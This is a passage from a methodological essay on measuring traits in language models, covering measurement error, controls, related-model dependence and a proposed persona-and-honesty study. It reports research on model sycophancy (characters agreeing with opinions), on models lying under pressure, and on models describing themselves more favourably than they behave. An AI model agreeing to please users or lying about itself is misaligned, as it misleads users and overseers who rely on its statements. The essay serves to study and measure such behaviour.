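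Researchers often try to rule out a common cause by controlling for it statistically. Suppose more capable models score higher on both honesty and conscientiousness. Capability correlates .70 with each score, and the two scores have no other connection, so they correlate .70 × .70 = .49. The partial correlation is the link that remains after removing what each score shares with capability:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

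Here x and y are the two trait scores and c is capability. If the researcher measures capability perfectly, the numerator is .49 − .49 = 0 and the link disappears, as it should. But suppose the measure is a single benchmark with a reliability of .60. By the attenuation formula, its correlation with each trait score is .70 × √.60 = .54. The partial correlation is then (.49 − .29) / (1 − .29) = .28.

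The researcher would report that honesty and conscientiousness are correlated "even after controlling for capability", although capability is the only reason they are. A larger sample makes this mistake more likely. With 100 models, the remaining partial correlation of .28 would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. A more reliable measure of capability would shrink the partial correlation, to only .09 if the measure's reliability were .90.

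*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) describes the same problem in political science, where researchers estimate traits such as ideology from survey answers. Error in one predictor generally biases the coefficients of any others that correlate with it, and the bias grows with the error.

Adding a control can also hide a real effect. When a researcher uses a noisy trait score to predict behaviour, the slope shrinks by the factor

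variance of the trait not explained by the controls / (that variance + error variance)

Suppose the trait has a variance of 1 and the scale has a reliability of .40, so the error variance is 1.5. Without controls, the factor is 1/2.5 = .40. If the researcher controls for capability, measured without error, and capability correlates .70 with the trait, only .51 of the trait variance remains. The error variance is still 1.5, so the factor falls to .51/2.01 = .25.

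### Corrections that use more of the data

Jerzak and Jessee recommend splitting the items of a scale into two sets and scoring each separately. The researcher then uses the correlation between the two scores to estimate their random error and correct the slope. In their applications, the correction changed estimates by as much as 50%, but in some cases hardly at all. For a two-item scale, each set would be a single item. If a response bias affects both sets in the same way, this correction fails for the same reason as Spearman's.

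They also show that a common alternative makes attenuation worse. Many political scientists draw a set of plausible trait scores for each respondent, run the analysis on each draw, and average the results. This is meant to account for uncertainty, but every draw contains extra noise that pulls the slope toward zero. Researchers can easily make a similar mistake with language models. If a researcher has 30 runs per model, calculates a correlation for each run and averages the 30 correlations, the average is as attenuated as a correlation from a single run. The researcher should instead average each model's runs first and then calculate one correlation.

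Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates what a result would be without measurement error. The researcher adds artificial error to the scores in increasing amounts, records how the result shrinks, and extends the curve back to the point of no error. Suppose a trait correlates .50 with a perfectly measured behaviour, and the trait scale has a reliability of .40. The observed correlation is .32. Doubling the error variance lowers it to .25, and tripling it lowers it to .21. Extending the correct curve back to zero error gives .50, but a quadratic curve through the three points gives only .41, so the estimate depends on which curve the researcher chooses.

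Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, used a language model to rate 16,940 interview answers and found that an answer's clarity didn't predict how much it contributed to a study's findings. To check whether noisy ratings were hiding a link, they applied SIMEX, adding noise according to how reliable each rating was. Clarity still had no significant effect. This is a sensible check on a null result, but the added noise is random, so the method can't reveal or remove a bias that the ratings share.

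A latent-variable model treats each trait as an unobserved cause of the answers and estimates the traits, the errors and the link between the traits together. Jerzak and Jessee use this joint estimation as their benchmark where it is feasible. Its main advantage for language models is that the researcher can include response bias as another unobserved cause, which pushes the raw answers to all items in the same direction. The researcher can separate this bias from the traits only if some items are reverse-keyed. With two items per trait and 25 language models, the estimates would also be very imprecise.

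### Agreeable characters that agree

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, report a link between agreeableness and sycophancy across characters. They wrote 275 short character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested 13 open models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Each model first rated every character on 40 agreeableness items, half of them reverse-keyed. It then played the character and responded to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement, such as "Don't you agree?" A program used keywords and patterns to score each reply as 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement or 0 for disagreement.

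In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed significantly more often, with correlations from .22 to .87. The table shows the two strongest results, the weakest of the nine, and the four models without a positive link. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the characters' agreeableness scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Spread | Correlation | Average agreement as characters | Agreement without a character |
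|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .20 | .87 | .05 | .36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | .20 | .85 | .06 | .12 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | .16 | .22 | .41 | .48 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | .06 | .01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | .08 | −.20 | .59 | .37 |
| Yi 6B | .09 | −.29 | .54 | .51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .21 | −.48 | .40 | .39 |

The errors discussed so far can't easily explain the positive correlations. The questionnaire is long and balanced, each agreement score comes from thousands of replies, and a preference for high numbers would not affect replies written in ordinary sentences. Three of the four failures also provide little evidence about the link. Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Yi gave all the characters similar agreeableness scores, which left little variation to correlate with anything, and Qwen 3 also agreed with every opinion. GPT-OSS 20B is the clearest exception because it did distinguish the characters. But its agreement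 scores had a standard deviation of only .03, so the negative correlation reflects small differences in behaviour.

The meaning of the link is less clear, because one description in the prompt determined both the questionnaire score and the replies. A character described as confrontational will disagree with people. The result shows that most of these models apply a description consistently in both tasks, but not that agreeableness and sycophancy are linked across models in their default state. Han and colleagues did not find this consistency when they told models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy on moral dilemmas. The behavioural measure is also close to agreeableness itself, since many of the opinions concern politics, ethics or personal choices, where a model can agree without saying anything false.

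The correlation also doesn't show how sycophantic a model is overall. In all nine models with a positive link, playing a character lowered average agreement below the model's ordinary level. In Llama 3.1 8B, a character two standard deviations above average in agreeableness would be expected to score about .19, well below the .36 without a character. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character may help the model hold its position. The keyword method might also miss agreement that a character words unusually. In either case, a developer who avoided agreeable characters because of the correlation could end up with a default assistant that agrees more often than almost any of them.

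### Two thousand invented people

De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) used much shorter scales in an older study, *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and three brief phrases of description. GPT-4 then rated each person on the BFI-10, on an eight-item scale of sensation seeking and on a nine-item scale for each trait of the dark triad. The researchers repeated each questionnaire ten times with the items in random order and averaged the answers.

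Some correlations matched those in the literature on people, at least in direction. Older characters scored lower on sensation seeking (−.48, compared with −.34 in people), and agreeable ones scored lower on Machiavellianism (−.72, compared with −.43). Others did not match:

| Pair of traits | GPT-4's characters | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and psychopathy | .50 | .01 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | −.26 | .21 |
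| Neuroticism and openness | .29 | −.12 |

Random error in the characters' scores can't explain these differences, because it shrinks correlations but doesn't reverse them, and sampling error is small with 2,000 respondents. The two-item scales were also quite reliable for the characters. The published standard deviations imply alphas from about .67 for agreeableness to .92 for extraversion, above the .30 to .60 for most BFI-10 scales among the Taiwanese students.

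A general tendency to choose high numbers is also unlikely to have caused the three mismatches, because every BFI-10 trait has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item. The correlations among the other four scales were all positive, and this tendency could still have inflated them to the extent that those scales' items are forward-keyed.

A more likely source is how GPT-4 associated characteristics with each other, both when it generated the characters and when it rated them. De Winter and colleagues tested the effect of the generation step by producing four more sets of 2,000 characters. Asking for "realistic" people changed the correlations little, while asking for descriptions in Big Five terms or for characters from films changed them more. The film characters were more malevolent on average, and their psychopathy scores had a standard deviation of 10.2 instead of 2.5.

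De Winter and colleagues suggest that such correlations might represent the relationships between traits more purely than human data do, since people's answers contain response biases. The correlations can't establish this, because a stereotype that GPT-4 applies to every character would be just as free of random error. The standard correction for measurement error can't settle the question either, because it would slightly increase the correlation of .50 between extraversion and psychopathy whether that link reflects something about people or only about the characters GPT-4 tends to invent.

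## What evidence would support a claim that two traits are linked?

Extraversion and psychopathy correlate at .50 among 2,000 characters invented by GPT-4, as measured by two particular scales. A more precise estimate wouldn't show whether the traits correlate in other models or how one trait affects the other. A claim that two traits are linked can mean at least four things, and each requires evidence that the previous one doesn't.

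| Claim | Invented example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The scores correlate in this sample | Among 60 chatbots tested in March, those with higher persona scores had higher honesty scores | A correlation, with an interval that allows for related models |
| The link survives new items and wordings | Other statements, paraphrases and answer orders give the same result | Balanced items that played no part in building the scales |
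| The traits are linked across models | Chatbots with a more stable persona lie less | Behavioural evidence for each trait, many unrelated models, and a check on common causes such as capability |
| Changing one trait changes the other | Making a chatbot's persona more stable makes it lie less | An experiment that changes the persona and then measures lying |

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a correlation of −.64 between self-described deference and guardedness across the 25 models, with an interval from about −.83 to −.33. This supports a claim that the two self-descriptions are linked. It doesn't show that deferential models are less guarded, because neither scale tracked people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Even the link between self-descriptions depends on the calculation. The −.64 is a correlation between average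 scores, while the two factors in the study's factor analysis correlated only .09. A researcher who hadn't chosen between these calculations in advance could have reported a strong link or almost none.

Lin's dual-validity framework, proposed in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), is a general way to match evidence to claims that combines psychometrics and causal inference. Psychometrics concerns what a score means, and its evidence includes the content of the items, the process that produces the answers, how the items vary together, relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the score. Causal inference concerns what a study's design allows a researcher to conclude, such as whether the manipulation caused a change and whether the effect would occur in other models. Lin argues that research on language models needs both, because the same answer often serves as a measurement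 and as the outcome of an experiment.

Stronger claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts may need to show only that it is accurate and consistent. Describing the model's own traits requires evidence about what the scores mean, and using the model to simulate people or explain human thought requires even more. Lin also adopts a strict definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score.

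The framework is a useful checklist, but it sets no thresholds. It is a review of other people's findings, and nobody has yet compared studies that follow it with studies that don't. Its advice to establish reliability first could mislead a researcher who relies on alpha, because the balanced two-item scale with an alpha of −1.08 would fail that step. Lin does warn about the opposite error, in which a general tendency to give flattering answers produces a high alpha.

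### A study of persona and honesty

To test the claim that models with a stronger persona are more honest, a researcher first has to define both terms. Here, a model has a strong persona if its tone, opinions and manner stay the same when the topic changes or the user pushes for something different. It is honest if its statements match its beliefs. The population is all general-purpose chatbots open to the public in a given month. The respondents are chatbots in their default state, so the results won't cover characters they are told to play.

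The researcher writes twelve items for each trait, half of them reverse-keyed. One persona item might be "My tone stays the same when a user tries to change it", and a reverse-keyed one "I take on whatever manner the user prefers". An item such as "I stay true to what I think" could belong to either trait, and a few items like that would make the two scores correlate even if the traits were unrelated. People who don't know the hypothesis sort the items by trait, and the researcher drops any they can't place. The researcher then gives the model each remaining item in a new conversation, in several paraphrases and with both answer orders.

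The researcher then divides each scale into two balanced sets of six items. The correlation between the two sets across the models estimates the reliability of six items for these respondents, and the Spearman-Brown formula extends the estimate to twelve. The researcher can use one set to find faulty items and leave the other untouched until the final test. The LLM-native study held out runs rather than items. It selected items on half of each model's runs and recalculated alpha on the rest, where it hardly changed (.931 to .972). Because the same models answered the same items in both halves, this check didn't test whether different items would give the same result.

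Both traits also need a behavioural measure. For honesty, the researcher can compare a model's answers under pressure with its stated beliefs, as Ren and colleagues did. For persona, people can read two replies on different topics and judge whether the same assistant wrote them. A model scores high if readers usually recognise that its replies come from the same assistant.

The two measures must not count the same behaviour twice. If a prompt pressures a model to lie by asking it to play a dishonest salesman, a model that keeps its own persona may refuse the role and so not lie. That refusal would count towards both persona stability and honesty, so the two scores would correlate because of the test's design. Scenarios that don't assign a role avoid this problem, such as one in which a user wants reassurance that a failing business plan is sound.

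A third trait serves as a control. Conciseness is a good choice because it sounds like a virtue, can be measured in behaviour by counting words, and has no obvious connection with lying. If self-described persona strength correlates as strongly with self-described conciseness as with self-described honesty, general self-praise likely explains both correlations.

Differences in general ability between models could also make two traits appear linked. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), scores on pairs of tasks correlated .66 on average across 45 models. After controlling for each model's general ability, measured by its average on the remaining tasks, the mean correlation was .09. Most of the apparent link between tasks came from some models being better overall. An average over many tasks is a less noisy control for ability than a single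 benchmark.

The researcher should settle all of this, including the scoring code, before collecting data. The LLM-native study had a public plan and a list of departures from it. The planned rule for choosing the number of factors gave 19, but the study settled on five by comparing several solutions. An earlier version of the analysis also failed to reverse the scores of items that ran in the opposite direction to their scale. For guardedness, the faulty score correlated −.42 with the correct one, and fixing the error removed a previously reported positive correlation. Running the code on invented data with a known answer would probably have exposed this mistake. For the persona study, the plan should name one main result, such as the correlation between the two behavioural measures after controlling for capability.

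### Two traits, two methods

The persona study measures each trait by questionnaire and by behaviour, which gives four scores per model. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed arranging the correlations between such scores in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The table helps show how much of a correlation comes from the traits and how much comes from measuring them with the same method.

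In the invented matrix below, the true correlation between the traits is .50, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities. Half of the variance in each questionnaire's scores comes from the trait it measures, and another fifth comes from a response habit common to both questionnaires.

| | Persona, questionnaire | Honesty, questionnaire | Persona, behaviour | Honesty, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
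| Persona, questionnaire | (.70) | | | |
| Honesty, questionnaire | .45 | (.70) | | |
| Persona, behaviour | .59 | .30 | (.70) | |
| Honesty, behaviour | .30 | .59 | .35 | (.70) |

In the next matrix the traits are unrelated. The response habit now accounts for 60% of the variance in each questionnaire score, and the trait for only 10%.

| | Persona, questionnaire | Honesty, questionnaire | Persona, behaviour | Honesty, behaviour |
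|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, questionnaire | (.70) | | | |
| Honesty, questionnaire | .60 | (.70) | | |
| Persona, behaviour | .26 | .00 | (.70) | |
| Honesty, behaviour | .00 | .26 | .00 | (.70) |

A study that used only questionnaires would find a correlation of .45 in the first case and .60 in the second, so the false link would look stronger than the real one. Correlations between different traits measured by different methods show the difference most clearly. Self-described persona strength correlates .30 with honest behaviour in the first matrix and .00 in the second.

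Campbell and Fiske also required two measures of the same trait to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the measures of different traits use the same method. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study that uses the matrix, lists this among their criteria. The first matrix meets this requirement (.59 against .45), but the second doesn't (.26 against .60). The requirement matters because two traits have to be distinct before they can be linked. If self-described persona strength predicted honest behaviour as well as self-described honesty did, the two questionnaires might be measuring the same trait.

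These patterns are hard to detect in small samples. With 50 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .30 runs from .02 to .53, and with 25 it runs from −.11 to .62. The LLM-native study reported correlations between its five scales and the Big Five across 25 models. The largest was .53, and none remained significant after correction for the 25 comparisons.

The methods also have to differ enough. Serapio-García and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, both self-rating questionnaires. A trait passed their test if the correlation between its two scales exceeded their correlations with other traits' scales by more than .40 on average. This would detect the response habit in the second matrix, because two questionnaires affected by it would correlate .70 for the same trait and .60 for different ones, a difference of only .10. It wouldn't detect a model that describes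 itself consistently on each trait but doesn't behave as described. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes direct questions, paraphrases and translations as the methods, which would help with the second of the four claims but has the same limitation for the third.

Behavioural tests can share a method too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly, and in some cases benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Using one language model to grade both behaviours in the persona study would therefore be unwise.

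### Choosing an action instead of rating oneself

Situational judgement tests, which employers use to select staff, are a possible third method. They describe a realistic situation and ask the respondent to choose among several plausible actions. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) built one for language models from 20 police scenarios written by psychologists. Each scenario has six possible actions, one for each HEXACO trait. GPT-4.1 produced variants by changing features such as the level of threat, and rewrote actions that fitted more than one trait. The models tested, mainly a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, answered as invented police officers of eight types.

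Scenario scores correlated .25 to .35 with HEXACO self-ratings and usually predicted results on other tests better than the self-ratings did. For example, the scenario score for agreeableness correlated .70 with a test of emotional understanding, compared with .51 for the self-rating. This is some evidence that choosing an action reveals more than agreeing with a description of oneself.

The test still has several weaknesses as a way to link traits. Its reliability was above .86, but this figure comes from repeated runs, and the answers hardly changed between runs. The scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variation in choices and the average effect of the character for only 3.8%, so a short version with two or three scenarios would provide little information about the character. Honesty-humility scores also correlated negatively with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats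 common misconceptions. The scenario score therefore can't be used as a measure of truthfulness, though the correlation doesn't show that "honest" characters lied, because TruthfulQA doesn't measure lying.

The answer format is also a problem. If the six traits were scored by simple counts, they would correlate negatively, by −.20 on average, as with forced-choice pairs. Their covariances with any outside test would also have to add up to zero, so if some traits went with better results, others would have to go with worse ones. Yost and colleagues report such an opposition, with warm traits such as agreeableness on one side and conscientiousness and extraversion on the other. The statistical model they used to estimate the traits may reduce this effect, but the format could still have caused the opposition. For the persona study, it would be better to have models rate each action separately,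 in everyday scenarios.

### Related models are not separate respondents

Lin warns against counting repeated replies from one model as separate respondents. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) extends the point to different models, which are not independent either, because developers build new versions from old ones and fine-tune each other's open models.

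*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) estimated how closely the benchmark results of related models correlate. The correlations were .44 to .65 for a base model and its instruction-trained version, about .78 for successive versions, and about .90 for copies saved during one training run. They depend heavily on the measure used, since the same family of saved copies correlated only .56 on another measure. A researcher therefore has to estimate the correlation between related models from the persona and honesty scores themselves.

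Suppose a study has n models in families of m, and that members of a family correlate f on one trait score and g on the other. If the traits are unrelated, the correlation between them varies by chance about as much as it would with this many independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × f × g)

If 40 models come from ten families of four, and scores within a family correlate .80 on both traits, the effective sample size is 40/2.92, or about 14. An analysis that treats the models as 40 independent respondents would find a significant link between unrelated traits about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

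Adding models from new developers therefore helps more than adding new versions from developers already in the sample. In the earlier example, detecting a true correlation of .50 with two scales of reliability .80 took 47 unrelated models. With two models from each developer and the same family correlations, it would take about 77 models from 39 developers.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a more pessimistic figure. The 17 models it tested, which process images and text, together had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. Their results on individual questions correlated .67 between models in the same family and .53 between models in different families. But most models get hard questions wrong, which makes even unrelated models correlate. Trait scores are less affected by this problem, so the figure shouldn't be applied to them.

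Resampling by family gives a more accurate interval. The researcher draws ten families at random from the ten in the study, allowing repeats, includes all the models in each, and calculates the correlation. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. Desai and colleagues resampled their 31 families this way. With only five or six families, the interval tends to be too narrow because so few can't represent the full range of families.

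Leaving out one developer's models at a time shows whether a single developer produces the result. In the LLM-native study, the correlation between self-described and human-rated verbosity was .40, and it ranged from .20 to .47 when each of the 17 developers was left out in turn. No correlation of .20 or more changed sign. This rules out one dominant developer, but it doesn't replace a confidence interval, and it can't detect a cause that affects all the developers' models.

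A third check separates differences between families from differences within them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) shuffled scores only among models of the same family. If the shuffled data correlate as strongly as the real data, the whole link comes from differences between families. For example, some developers might train all their models both to keep a steady manner and to tell the truth, although neither trait affects the other. The traits would then be correlated across developers, but the correlation could reflect company policy.

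Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate correlations between and within language families separately, and the same method would suit language models. A company's name doesn't always identify a model's family, since one company may build on another's model without saying so. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees from models' outputs, which can help when developers don't publish a model's origins.

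### Changing the persona and measuring the lies

Even a link that holds within families could have a common cause, such as model size. An experiment can rule this out by changing one model's persona and keeping everything else the same. The researcher might fine-tune one copy on conversations in which the assistant keeps its manner, and another on the same conversations with the assistant's manner changing to match the user's. None of the training examples should involve telling the truth or lying. The raters who match replies then check that the first copy's persona has become more stable, and the honesty test shows whether it lies less. Repeating the experiment with several base models and training sets helps check that the effect isn't peculiar to one of them. To test for an effect in the opposite direction, the researcher can train other copies to be more honest and then measure their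 persona.

A questionnaire can't replace the behavioural measures here, because training can change how a model answers questionnaires in general. If fine-tuning raises every answer by half a point, scores on two forward-keyed scales rise together, as if a stronger persona had made the model more honest. Balanced keying guards against this, but not against training that makes the model describe itself more favourably. Only behavioural measures can show whether anything besides the self-description has changed.

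Ordinary instruction training seems to have effects of this kind. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. On the PVQ-40, the average share of variance in item scores explained by the value an item measured rose from 42% to 61%. The increase was smaller in all four models when the items hid the value, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The training may therefore have partly taught the models to respond to recognisable items.

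Han and colleagues found that instruction-trained models scored higher than their base versions on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. All five traits were related to self-regulation in the trained models, but only two were in the base versions. They interpret this as a sign of a more coherent personality. But most of these changes make the models look better, so a shared tendency to give answers that make them look good could also explain the results. Each group also contained only six models, from four families, and repeated answers from the same model don't make that sample larger.

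A model may also infer more from a prompt than the researcher intended. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model predicted whether shoppers would buy a product at different prices. When the price rose from $5 to $8, the model treated competitors' prices and other conditions as having changed too, and its predicted demand at first rose with price. A prompt that describes a steadfast character could likewise suggest someone principled, and therefore truthful. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, a prompt meant to raise self-regulation had an even clearer effect on conscientiousness scores than on self-regulation scores. Adding a prompt for a steadfast but deceitful character would help to separate steadfastness from truthfulness.

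Yost and colleagues found that Gemma did better on TruthfulQA when playing a police officer than in its default state, for all eight types of officer. Giving a small model a particular kind of character therefore improved its score on a test of truthfulness, but this doesn't establish the persona claim that a steadier persona reduces lying.

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly instead of describing a character in words. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering along an extraversion direction changed which five self-descriptions a model chose from a set of ten. The effect disappeared when the prompt also contained a character description, so an intervention that works in one setting can fail in another. Choosing a self-description is also not the same as behaving that way.

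### When a short scale is enough

Some uses of a short scale don't need a full study. For example, a developer with 500 saved versions of a model can give each one two items, then test those with the most unusual scores more thoroughly. The selected versions will be less unusual than their two-item scores suggest. If the reliability is .40 and the average score is 3.5, a version that scores 4.5 has an expected true score of 3.9. The screen will also miss some versions that a longer test would have identified, and a screen for honesty could miss the versions that lie about themselves.

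Short scales are better at tracking large changes in one model. Because the wording stays the same, any oddity in an item affects every measurement alike and mostly cancels out in the comparison. If random word choice gives each answer a standard deviation of 0.4, a researcher using two items with 20 runs each can detect a change of about 0.2 points between two versions. A half-point jump is then clearly a change in the answers, but the researcher still has to find out whether the trait or the answering style changed.

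In exploratory work, researchers can use a short scale to choose which links to study properly. They might look for links in models from half of the developers, then test the most promising one with new items on models from the other half.

The lack of a correlation between two short scales is rarely strong evidence that the traits are unrelated. Suppose two scales with a reliability of .40 correlate .05 across 50 unrelated models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −.23 to .32, and correcting its ends for random error widens it to −.58 to .81, so the traits could still be strongly linked in either direction. With the same correlation, reliabilities of .80 and 200 models, the corrected interval would run from −.11 to .23, and the researcher could rule out a strong link. This assumes that the scales share no bias, since a shared bias could cancel out a negative link and leave a correlation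 of zero.

A null result can still be enough to rule out a scale for a particular use. If a two-item honesty score has almost no correlation with lying across 200 varied models, developers shouldn't use it to choose an honest model, whether the cause is random error, response bias or false self-description.
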